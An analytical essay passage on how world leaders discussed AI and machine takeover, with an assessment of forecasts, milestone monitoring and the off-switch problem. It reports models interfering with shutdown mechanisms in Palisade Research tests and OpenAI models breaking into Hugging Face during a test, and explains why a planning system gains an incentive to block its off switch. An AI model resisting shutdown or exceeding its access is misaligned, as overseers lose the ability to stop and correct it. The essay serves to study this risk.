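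In an earlier passage, officials noted that since the 1950s researchers had kept promising breakthroughs that stayed "about 20 years away". They wrote that the government's "first focus" was on the systems that already existed. But they took "the firm stance" that Britain should watch how the technology evolved, take the possibility of general AI seriously, and steer it in a "human-aligned direction". They added that AI could disrupt the world long before any system "wakes up", which slightly misses the point, because a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal without being awake.

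This is deprioritisation, with a reason that others can dispute and an order to keep looking. Obama's officials had taken much the same line in 2016, but the British officials gave more people something to do:

- Within six months, the government would set up "horizon scanning functions" to make itself more aware of AI safety.
- The Office for AI, a small unit shared by the business and digital departments, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks. This included checking how much technical expertise the government had.
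- Over a year or more, officials would work with defence, national security and leading researchers to learn how to "mitigate catastrophic risks".

The government attached no money to any of these commitments. Elsewhere in the document it counted more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014. The items it listed include £250 million for health and £250 million for self-driving vehicles, but nothing for the safety of general AI. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers on catastrophic risk at Oxford and Cambridge, commended the government for the commitments and asked it to fund them in the coming spending review. The £100 million for an AI taskforce came only in 2023, under Rishi Sunak.

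### Did the sentence come from the speech?

Nothing public ties Johnson's speech to the national AI strategy, and three accounts of the strategy's origins start elsewhere. The strategy itself traced its history through the industrial strategy of 2017 and an agreement with the AI industry in 2018. It also credited the AI Council, a group of outside advisers whose January 2021 roadmap had called for a national strategy. The University of Birmingham likewise traced the plan to the Council's roadmap and to a 2017 report on growing the industry. CMS Law-Now's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a law firm's summary, added a House of Lords report from late 2020.

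In the passage on general AI, officials supported the claim that worry about AI safety is "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field" with a link to a 2016 magazine article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Stuart Russell, who had signed the May 2014 warning in The Independent, wrote it with the political scientist Allan Dafoe. So the officials had been reading the researchers, and would have found the argument there even if Johnson had never mentioned a terminator. The passage pleasantly surprised readers who cared about the subject. On a web forum popular with people who study extreme risks, one commenter under *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy, released today* was impressed by the quality of the advice the government must have received, and nobody in the discussion mentioned the prime minister.

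Two people might link the speech to the strategy, but neither link is strong. Cummings might have pressed the subject inside Downing Street, but he left in November 2020, ten months before the strategy came out. Dowden had answered for the 2020 summit and then ran the digital department from February 2020 until a week before publication, so he at least knew both the speech and the plan, but it is only a guess that he remembered the speech when approving the plan. Dorries and Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, signed the foreword, which is about growth, fraud detection and climate change and does not mention general AI.

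### The markers, for the summit and for the terminators

The invitation to London easily meets the first two markers of a policy signal. Johnson said what his government would do, and he gave a city and a year. Officials also recorded the plan in Dowden's answer and later in G7 documents. On the fifth marker, May had already claimed the theme of ethical AI, but the summit appears to have been Johnson's own addition, and a recognisable version of it followed, more than a year late and with far fewer countries. The speech was a moderately good signal for the ethics of technology in general.

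It also shows how little a leader risked by such a promise before 2023. In Fearon's terms, Johnson had tied his hands by making a public commitment he could be punished for breaking. But no summit took place in 2020, and apart from the MP who asked about it, hardly anyone seems to have minded.

Johnson's question about the terminators meets none of the markers. He did not say what the state would do about machines that turn on people, and he assigned nobody to work on the problem. He did not return to the subject in his later speeches to the UN. On the day his officials published their sentence about general AI, he was in New York again, speaking to the Assembly about climate change. When he did talk about AI, he described it as a tool. In November 2020 he told Parliament that it would help a soldier facing an ambush to choose between an air strike, a swarm of drones and a cyberattack. The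 2021 strategy would satisfy the fourth marker if it had come from the speech, but the evidence suggests it came from other sources.

Johnson's remark was a deflection by the definition used here. He raised the possibility of takeover, moved on to chickens and Greek myth, and then rejected pessimism about science in general. His only reason was that people had been wrong to fear earlier inventions, which does not help anyone check whether this fear is also wrong.

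The British government put the matter plainly to the same Assembly in September 2023, a year after Johnson left office, when Dowden returned to New York as deputy prime minister to announce the summit at Bletchley Park. LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) quoted him as saying the summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines".

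## Which other leaders spoke about advanced AI, and what did they warn of instead?

Obama, Putin and Johnson each briefly raised the possibility of machines acting against people. Most other leaders who talked about AI in these years warned about people and organisations, such as companies that know too much, officials who cannot explain a computer's decision, or rival countries that get ahead. Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, gave the strongest of these warnings. In the week he announced a national AI strategy, he said AI could damage democracy itself.

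### Macron in March 2018

Macron announced a national AI strategy on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris. The same week, WIRED published an interview in which its editor, Nicholas Thompson, asked him why France was joining a race with the United States and China.

Axios' *Macron on how AI will shape the future, and threaten democracy* (2018) reported that Macron thought AI could jeopardise democracy and "totally dismantle our national cohesion and the way we live together". He gave the example of medical records, which could transform health care but which private companies could also abuse. He expected citizens to start asking what lay behind the algorithms that affected their lives. He said people would eventually reject the technology if governments did not deal with bias from the beginning.

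This is strong language, but in Macron's example the company that misuses the records controls its software, and the citizen has lost control. As a remedy, he said that algorithms used by the French government, and by companies that receive public funding, would be open and transparent, according to *French President* (2018), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC. Part of this promise was older than his presidency, since a 2016 French law already required public bodies to tell people when an algorithm had contributed to a decision about them.

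At the Collège de France that morning, the mathematician Stéphane Mallat explained why openness might not be enough. He said that a learning algorithm contains a very large number of parameters that nobody fixes in advance (Cassard, 2019, *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle*). The program sets them as it learns from examples, so a borrower probably couldn't learn from its published code why she had been refused a loan.

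Macron came closest to the subject of machine control when he talked about weapons and cars. He was "dead against" letting AI kill, because he said somebody always has to be responsible. He called it "pure imagination" that cars would operate without drivers, and said that people would have to make the critical choices, as they do in aeroplanes. While his position on weapons was about what governments should allow, this was a prediction, and it soon failed. By the end of 2020 the public could order a taxi with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. People can hand critical choices to machines without a takeover, because the machines are cheaper or more convenient.

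He was more relaxed about work. He said change could destroy jobs "in the very short run" but would create others, and that trying to block it was useless. He worried more about the big American technology companies, which he complained paid too little tax in Europe. He thought Americans might one day decide that these companies were "too big to be governed" and break them up.

He developed this theme in November 2018 at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting held that year in Paris. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2018), he contrasted a "Californian" internet, which private companies dominate, with a Chinese one under state control. He said of the companies, "I don't want to hand over all my decisions to them", because nobody had elected them. If he had been talking about machines, this would be a fair statement of the worry about takeover. But in the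 same speech he said AI could recognise a terrorist video but was "not yet clever enough" to detect irony or parody.

Neither Axios nor Cassard reports Macron using the words "superintelligence" or "singularity". Both wrote summaries and could have omitted a passing mention, but a journalist would probably have reported a warning about machines taking over.

One line from Macron's speech also suggests that he was talking about specialised rather than general AI. Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy* quotes him as saying that the AI revolution "won't happen in 50 or 60 years, it's happening right now". DINSIC, the French state's digital directorate, opened its presentation *Intelligence artificielle* with the same line. It was a useful answer to people like Trump's Treasury secretary, who had put job losses at least that far off, but it could only be true of specialised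 AI, since no other kind existed in 2018. A leader who wants voters to take today's AI seriously has a reason not to mention general AI, which may be decades away and makes the whole subject sound like science fiction.

Macron's government had invited people who thought about general AI. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2014 warning with Hawking, appeared that morning with Mallat in a session on what neural networks can and cannot do. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed global competition with the head of France's national research centre. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, talked to the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, about creating industrial champions. Altman and Hassabis ran organisations that openly aimed to build general AI, but the programme included no session with either of them on whether people could control it.

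### The money and the panel

Cassard lists four aims in the strategy Macron announced:

- strengthen French research and attract talented people;
- open up data so that French companies could grow;
- fund projects in areas such as health and transport;
- set the terms of a political and ethical debate about AI.

The government also planned a national programme under Inria, the state institute for computer science, with four or five specialised institutes at universities, and wanted to double the number of places for AI students.

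Macron promised about €1.5 billion over his five-year term, including nearly €400 million for competitive projects and high-risk innovation. Official sources disagree about whether all of it was public money. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research said it was, while France Alumni's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in France*, a page for former foreign students, said €500 million would come from private sources. The ministry is the better authority on public spending. Even if €500 million was private, France promised roughly twice as much public money as Russia later budgeted for its federal AI project.

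The strategy in the speech rested on a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. The prime minister, Édouard Philippe, requested the report, and Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) worked on it from September 2017 to March 2018. They heard 450 people and consulted 1,600 more online. Villani summed up the result as experimentation, sharing and sovereignty. By sovereignty he meant protecting citizens by law, choosing which industries to support, and deciding "which values we write into the algorithms". Johnson asked for something close to this at the United Nations eighteen months later, when he called for technologies to reflect free countries' values by design.

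France also appointed a national coordinator to carry out the plan. OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019) records a hearing at which members of the French parliament's technology assessment office, including Villani, questioned him. The hearing took place on 26 September 2019, two days after Johnson invited the world to a summit planned for 2020, which did not take place that year.

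Macron's proposal for a "GIEC" for artificial intelligence was the most interesting one for anyone worried about general AI. GIEC is the French name for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Macron wanted independent experts from around the world to measure scientific developments and organise democratic debate about them. Obama's officials had asked a single US government subcommittee to watch for milestones. An international panel could have done this for everyone, and more publicly.

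France and Canada turned the idea into the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which began in June 2020 with 15 members, including the United States and the European Union but not China. Its working groups dealt with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. None had the task of tracking progress towards general AI. Governments came closer to Macron's comparison after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which commissioned an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control.

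### Hollande, a year earlier

François Hollande, Macron's predecessor, had come closer to the takeover question. He signed the introduction to the press pack for France IA, the AI plan his government presented on 21 March 2017 (French Ministry of Higher Education and Research, *La stratégie IA en France*, 2017). He wrote that few technologies stir the imagination as much as AI. He said the prospect of "truly intelligent machines", able to carry out increasingly complex and varied tasks by themselves, called up a whole mythology, including freedom from exhausting work, "the fantasy of something beyond Man" and fears of killer robots.

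That is a fair description of general AI, with a hint of superintelligence. Hollande said this imaginary world would probably become real sooner than people had recently believed, but his examples were driverless cars, predictive medicine, security systems and companion robots. He also described the fears, including those about killer robots, as fears that people would misuse the technology. He then moved on to French universities, French industry and the risk of becoming a "captive consumer" of technology designed in other countries.

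The plan follows the introduction closely. Seventeen working groups had met for less than two months and produced about fifty proposals. The government promised a strategic committee, shared research equipment, a bid to coordinate a European research project worth €1 billion, and investments of more than €25 million each in ten start-ups within five years. Two other promises dealt with public worries. The data protection authority would conclude a debate on the ethics of algorithms by October, and a government think tank would study the effect of AI on jobs.

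The organisers mostly responded to the larger fears with better publicity. To win people over to the technology, they asked designers what AI project could symbolise the 21st century as the Eiffel Tower symbolises the 19th, and let the public vote on the answers. Russia's federal project later set aside money for the same purpose. In both countries, officials treated public fear as an obstacle to adoption without first asking whether any of it was justified.

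Hollande left office in May 2017, so his government had almost no time to carry out the plan. But Villani, who had sat on the plan's steering committee, drew on its findings in his report for Macron.

A better-known remark by Hollande about technology comes from a speech that does not mention AI (Software Heritage, 2017). On 3 April 2017, he said that people should neither be afraid of technology nor fall into "a form of deification" of the tool. He was speaking at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, to celebrate an agreement to preserve the world's software in an archive.

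### Merkel and Philippe

In 2016, Angela Merkel, then chancellor of Germany, warned that algorithms that are not transparent "can lead to a distortion of our perception" and "narrow our breadth of information". EPIC presented this as similar to Macron's view, and both leaders wanted algorithms to be transparent. But Merkel was talking about systems that choose what people see, while Macron was also thinking of systems that decide what people get. Neither kind needs to be very intelligent to do harm. For example, a simple program that shows angry people more of what makes them angry would fit Merkel's description.

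On 23 May 2018 Édouard Philippe, Macron's prime minister, closed a meeting of technology executives in Paris by warning that when something has no framework, "it may end up escaping us". He was referring to the digital revolution and the data it produces, though the line sounds like a warning about takeover (Philippe 2018, *Discours de M. Édouard Philippe, Premier ministre*). His answer was the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law that came into force two days later.

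Philippe mentioned AI only as something France was investing in. He quoted Spider-Man's rule about great power and great responsibility and applied it to the executives in his audience. He also said that, as in boxing, you can dodge the blows but can't refuse the fight. Like Macron, he assumed that the technology was coming and that a country had to take part to influence it. Someone who feared takeover might reply that taking part doesn't help if whoever builds the technology can't control it.

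Philippe doubted that anyone could foresee all the consequences of progress, but was certain that not thinking about them would cause problems. This bears on general AI more than he probably intended. He listed consequences for the environment, welfare, security, public opinion and political systems, but did not mention loss of control over the machines, though it would have fitted the list.

### Trump on the same day as Johnson

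Donald Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019, hours before Johnson's speech about terminators. He did not mention AI, but warned that totalitarian ideologies combined with "modern technology" could produce "new and disturbing forms of suppression and domination" (Trump 2019, *Remarks at the United Nations General Assembly*). He said the United States was screening foreign technology and investments more carefully, and accused a few social media platforms of acquiring "immense power" over what people could see and say.

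Despite their different styles, Trump and Johnson both feared that states would use technology for repression, and both worried about private companies with too much power over citizens. Johnson also asked about machines that turn on people, but quickly moved on.

Trump did not mention AI in New York, but his government already had an AI policy, which included research on safety, so little can be inferred from the omission.

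### How often did AI come up at the United Nations?

Each September, nearly every country gives a speech in the General Debate of the UN General Assembly. The speeches are public, take place at the same time each year, and aren't prompted by questions, so the debate is one of the few places where one can compare what leaders chose to talk about over many years.

Researchers have compiled speeches from the UN General Debate into a public, searchable collection. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) describes the first version, which contained 7,314 statements from 198 countries, given between 1970 and 2014. Speakers usually use their own language, so the collection relies on English versions. For speeches before 1992, the researchers had to run character-recognition software on poor images of typewritten pages. *UN Speeches*, from the United Nations General Debate Corpus,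 now covers 1946 to the present, and users can search it by word, country and year.

Not all these speakers were leaders. The researchers counted 1,909 speeches by heads of state or government and reported that as 44.3% of the total, which implies that they knew the speaker's rank for only about 4,300 speeches. Ministers and ambassadors gave more than half of those speeches. The number of speeches that mention AI therefore reflects what governments wanted to say, but overstates how many leaders said it themselves.

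Digital Watch, a service that follows internet policy, has its own counts. It looks for digital issues in general, which include cybercrime, internet access and online trade as well as AI. The narrower counts of AI come partly from news reports:

| Year | Speeches on digital issues | Speeches that raised AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 47 | 3 |
| 2018 | 63 | — |
| 2019 | 84 | — |
| 2022 | 92 | "Only a few countries" |
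| 2023 | 94 | 39, or more than 20 |

The figures for digital issues in the first three rows come from Digital Watch's *Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly's 74th session* (2019). The number rose by a third in the year of Johnson's speech, and it rose in most other years too. eTrade for all's *UNGA 77 in brief* names 2020 as the exception, when nearly every speaker focused on Covid.

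AP's *AI is on the world's mind* gives the figure of three speakers on AI for 2017. In his 2023 speech, which *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* reproduces in part on a web forum, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recalled that only two other leaders had used the term when he raised the subject in 2017. That matches AP's figure if AP counted him.

Leaders still rarely mentioned AI five years later. Digital Watch's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023) found that 91 countries and the European Union discussed digital issues in 2022, but only a few, such as the Philippines and Rwanda, mentioned AI. ChatGPT was released two months after that session. Digital Watch (2023), whose staff used software to help analyse the transcripts, counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI in 2023. AP put the number at more than 20. The two figures do not strictly conflict, and part of the gap may come from how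 each organisation treated passing mentions.

Whether something counts as a mention is often a matter of judgement. Digital Watch discussed Trump's half-sentence about "modern technology" in a section on what speakers had left unsaid, though a more generous reader could have counted it as a reference to digital issues. Searching for exact words avoids this problem but misses any speech about thinking machines that never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

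The labels can also mislead. Digital Watch's review of the 2018 debate, *73rd Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 73)*, listed "the uncontrolled growth of AI" among the risks that featured highly. The phrase could refer to machines getting out of control, but it could equally refer to companies developing AI faster than governments could regulate it, which is a more usual complaint at the United Nations. The review's examples of security concerns are cybercrime, terrorism and interference in elections.

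Digital Watch also found the 2019 speeches vaguer than the previous year's, with few new ideas or concrete proposals. Slovenia cited an estimate that AI would do as much as 80% of future work, and Guterres feared that the United States and China would split the world in two, each half with its own internet and AI. By that standard, Johnson's invitation to a summit in London was unusually specific.

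The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found that at least 42 countries raised autonomous weapons in 2019, either in the General Assembly or in its committee on disarmament. The committee's members are diplomats, so leaders may have made few of these remarks. Still, the count suggests that governments were much more willing to discuss armed machines under military command than machines that escape human control.

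Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library for discussions of risks to human survival. They found 97 mentions, of which 67 were about nuclear war, leaving 30 for all other dangers, including AI. So remarks about machine takeover were scarce partly because remarks about any cause of human extinction other than nuclear war were scarce.

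### What a list of quotations misses

Hollande's introduction of March 2017 and Philippe's speech are both in French, so readers who know only English will miss a good deal. Translation can also add a meaning. At UNESCO, Hollande said that people must be able to *maîtriser* technology, which can mean either to control it or to be good at using it. He probably meant the second, because he went on to talk about training teachers and teaching children to code. But in a collection of remarks about AI takeover, it would be tempting to translate the verb as "control".

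Journalists and campaigners also choose the quotes that suit them. EPIC, which campaigns for algorithmic transparency, focused on that subject in its notice about Macron's interview. Axios put his fear for democracy in its headline. Someone compiling remarks about killer robots could have led with "dead against", and all three would be quoting him correctly. A joke about terminators is repeated much more widely than a paragraph about data, so this selection probably makes the takeover remarks of Obama, Putin and Johnson look more typical of their thinking than they were.

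The table below is a sample that leaves out the leaders of China, India, Japan and Canada, among others. Their absence doesn't mean they said nothing about advanced AI. Of the leaders included, only Obama, Putin and Johnson spoke of machines turning against people, with Hollande a partial exception.

| Leader | Date | Danger named | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park Geun-hye | March 2016 | South Korea falls behind in AI | Urgent |
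| Angela Merkel | 2016 | Hidden algorithms narrow what people see | Sober |
| Barack Obama | October 2016 | Hackers and lost jobs now; takeover much later, if ever | Relaxed, with a joke |
| François Hollande | March 2017 | Misuse and dependence on foreign technology; killer robots in passing | Hopeful |
| Vladimir Putin | 1 September 2017 | Somebody else monopolises AI | Grand |
| Vladimir Putin | 21 September 2017 | Machines "eat us" | Joking, then doubtful |
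| Emmanuel Macron | March 2018 | Damage to democracy, hidden bias, private power | Serious and practical |
| Édouard Philippe | May 2018 | Digital change escapes the law | Genial |
| Donald Trump | 24 September 2019 | Repressive states and powerful social media companies | Combative |
| Boris Johnson | 24 September 2019 | Surveillance and automated decisions; terminators in one question | Comic, then earnest |
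| Vladimir Putin | December 2020 | Machines that teach themselves, and careless people | Confident |

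## Were the leaders' arguments about machine takeover sound?

Obama told WIRED that general AI was a long way off and joked that somebody could stand near the power cord. Joi Ito, in the same conversation, added that people could watch for the necessary breakthroughs. Arkady Volozh, the head of Yandex, assured Putin that excavators don't eat anybody, and Johnson reminded the UN that people had once been afraid of a steam locomotive. All of these remarks are arguments, even the jokes. Each could have been sensible when the speaker made it and still have turned out wrong, so each needs to be judged separately against the evidence available at the time and the evidence of 2026.

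### General AI is far off

Obama's officials gave a time frame for his estimate. In the letter that opens its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council called it "very unlikely" that machines would match broad human intelligence in the next 20 years.

A few months earlier, between 3 May and 28 June 2016, a group from Oxford, Yale and the AI Impacts project had put a similar question to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, the researchers gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

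The 50% date, 2061, is consistent with what Obama said, but the 10% date, 2025, is hard to square with the Council's letter. A straight line between the two points gives a chance of about 22% by 2036. That is higher than the chance of rolling a six with one die, which few people would call very unlikely.

The best defence of the Council comes from the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which is logically almost the same question. These researchers gave a 50% chance within 122 years and only a 10% chance within 20 years, which fits "very unlikely" quite well. The change of wording had moved the 50% date by more than seventy years. Past predictions also supported the Council. It noted that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat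 people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. It also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, although that counts against late dates as much as early ones.

The experts' forecasts varied with where they had studied, but not clearly with their seniority or number of citations. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected it in 74. A president with American-trained advisers could therefore hear a much later date than one whose advisers had trained in Beijing, even if neither group knew more than the other.

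For several years the experts' date hardly moved, and then it moved quickly:

| Year of survey | Date by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The 2019 figure comes from Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and uses a slightly looser definition, "every or almost every task". The other figures are from the AI Impacts series, as reported in a Hungarian article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The wording of the question also still affected the answers in 2024, when respondents who considered all occupations gave 2098.

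By late 2026 the experts disagreed at least as widely as in 2016. The Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual State of AI Report but didn't define it. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters gave a median of 2050 for a defined standard, AI that beats top experts at 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. In October the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% of them thought general AI already existed, 4% thought it impossible, and 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to show what the field as a whole believes, but it does show that researchers disagree even about whether general AI already exists or is possible.

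Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record in geopolitics, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The result favors Todd's own view, since he had argued in 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he judged his own forecasts too slow as well. Eighteen months is also a short test, and progress may slow.

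It was reasonable for Obama to say in 2016 that general AI was probably decades away, but his officials were too confident when they nearly ruled it out for 20 years. No machine had met the survey's strict definition by the end of 2026, so the forecast of a long wait has held up for ten years. But the date experts forecast for general AI came 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, and the officials' claim that it was very unlikely by 2036 now looks much less safe than it did.

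Even a correct estimate of the date does not settle what to do. A distant problem can justify work now, just as a 25-year-old has reason to save for a retirement forty years away. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of researchers agreed that an argument by Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. Yet 63% thought working on it at that moment was less valuable than other work in the field. Almost half still wanted society to give research on AI risks a higher priority than it had. Obama's ranking of hackers above takeover was close to what the experts believed, but many of them would have supported spending more on the risk of takeover.

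### People can watch for the breakthroughs

Ito thought general AI needed a dozen or two breakthroughs, and his idea of monitoring them was good in 2016. Universities and commercial laboratories published most of their basic research, so a government could follow the field by reading it. If general AI needed even a dozen separate breakthroughs, it seemed unlikely that all of them would go unnoticed.

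A milestone is useful as a warning only if it comes well before the danger, people can agree that it has happened, and somebody is ready to respond. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues offers a test of the first condition because it also asked researchers about 32 precisely described milestones. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within about six years, and AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, in about 34 years. The order turned out to be the reverse. No robot had met the laundry standard by 2022, when the forecast fell due. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best student had scored 90. An official who treated the laundry robot as an early sign and the Putnam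 result as a late one would have been falsely reassured by the lack of a laundry robot.

The researchers also gave inconsistent answers about their own jobs. The idea of a singularity depends on AI that can do AI research. Respondents expected that job to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, but on average they gave a 50% chance that machines could do *every* task within 45 years. These estimates conflict because AI research is one of those tasks.

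The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is discouraging on the second condition. Its organisers asked researchers when AI systems would be able to improve themselves with little human help. Playtech reported that 26% thought this had already happened, while 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. Officials with orders to act when self-improving AI appeared could therefore get conflicting advice from these researchers about whether it had.

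Obama's officials had given their subcommittee on AI the job of watching for milestones. Twenty departments and agencies sat on it, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, a serious membership for a body dealing with a danger decades away. But nobody had instructions for what to do if AI reached a milestone.

The Council had also recommended surveying experts repeatedly to detect changes of opinion. Researchers outside government ran such surveys, which are the closest these ideas came to producing a working warning system. As the table above shows, the biggest shift, twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT had already drawn wide public attention. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, summarised the latest report of a Stanford study whose first edition the Council had cited in 2016. The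 report's panel wrote that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be today.

Ito was right that the breakthroughs would be visible. He and Obama underestimated how much people would disagree about what they had seen.

### Somebody can pull the plug

Obama's joke about the power cord resembles an idea that the mathematician Alan Turing raised in a 1951 radio talk. Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he did not find this very reassuring and said the prospect of such machines could still cause anxiety.

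Switching the machine off worked for every program that existed in 2016. AlphaGo could not have stopped someone from switching off its computers in the middle of a match. The difficulty arises with a system that can plan, because being switched off would keep it from reaching its goal. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee, and success counts as 10 points. If there is a one in ten chance that someone will switch it off on the way, leaving the switch alone is worth 9 points on average, while blocking it is worth 10. The robot would therefore block the switch even if it had no fear of death.

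Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether a designer could remove this incentive. Unlike the coffee robot, their robot aims at whatever is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 to its owner if they are rubbish and −10 if they are her grandmother's letters. The robot estimates a 60% chance that they are rubbish.

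- **Acting at once** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switching itself off** is worth 0.
- **Asking an owner who always judges correctly** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she lets the rubbish go and saves the letters.

The robot scores 4 points higher on its own goal if its owner can stop it, so it has a reason to leave the switch working.

If the owner is careless and gets it wrong 40% of the time, she lets the robot throw out rubbish in only 60% of the cases where she should, which adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6. She also lets it throw out letters in 40% of the cases where she shouldn't, which subtracts 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.6. Asking her is then worth 2, the same as not asking, so the robot no longer has an incentive to ask.

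The break-even point is easy to understand. A robot that acts alone on these papers will be wrong 40% of the time, so asking helps only if the owner is wrong less often than that. The more confident the robot is, the better her judgement has to be:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 10% of the time | Ask an owner who errs 40% of the time |
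|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

In the bottom row the robot is certain, so it gains nothing by asking a perfect owner and does worse by asking anyone else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses rationally, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot with no doubt about what the person wants will defer only to someone who makes no mistakes. Sometimes this is desirable. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the child switch it off.

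The obvious lesson for designers is to build systems that are unsure of their goals, but a robot with too little confidence in its judgement is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general AI because it would have an enormous range of possible actions.

There are good objections to the model. The robot is assumed to act in the person's interests, unlike the missile-launching algorithm that worried Obama. Asking is valuable because only the person knows what the action is worth, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows formally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot could find this out in some other way, it might disable the switch, look for the answer, and then decide for itself. They also assume that the robot honestly describes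 its plan and then carries it out as described. If it says only "I'm going to tidy the study," the owner can't save the letters because he doesn't know they are at risk.

The flat 40% error rate in the example is harsher than the paper's model of human mistakes, in which people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. Companies also train today's language models on text and on people's reactions, rather than writing down a goal and attaching probabilities to it. Researchers therefore need an experiment to find out whether a particular model will let someone stop it, because they can't deduce that from a theorem about ideal robots.

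Palisade Research, a Californian group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran such experiments in 2025. Some leading language models, working on simple tasks in a test environment, sometimes interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down. A few did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown, while others complied. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the models stopped resisting when told plainly that shutdown took priority over the task. Both results pose a problem for the power-cord argument. If DeepMind's explanation is right, the systems had no drive to survive, but careless wording could still leave people unable to use the switch. None of these models could have stopped a person determined to cut the power.

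Obama's plan also depended on someone noticing when to pull the plug. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The OpenAI researchers running the test had not known about the break-in, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. They were about as well placed as anyone to stop it.

Obama's joke was true of AI in 2016, but it was already a weak answer to Bostrom. Steve Omohundro had published the argument about self-preservation in 2008, and Bostrom's institute had raised the problem with Obama's science office. "The Off-Switch Game" appeared in November 2016, after the Roosevelt Room conversation.

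### Earlier machines did no such thing

Volozh's comparison with excavators and cars in September 2017 was a sensible answer to the common mistake of assuming that a machine must be a threat if it is better than us at something. He made it in an exchange that IBTimes UK's *Putin says when AI will 'eat us'* took from RT. Those machines, like AlphaGo, far outdo people at one job, but that plainly hasn't made them dangerous in the way Putin's question suggested.

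TASS, the official news agency, reported a milder question. In its *Yandex forecasts industrial revolution in 2020s*, Putin asks when artificial intelligence will "consume" the human kind, and Yandex staff tell him that it will hardly ever replace human intelligence. The excavator comparison is an even better answer to this version of the question, because digging machines replaced many people who dug with shovels, and those people mostly found other work.

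Putin's objection, "They don't think", identifies the important difference. An excavator has no plans that would go better if its driver lost the key. Excavators' safe record is therefore evidence only about machines without plans. Learning about machines with plans would require a record of such machines, and in 2017 there was hardly any. The objection does not show that AI thinks, or that a thinking machine would harm anyone.

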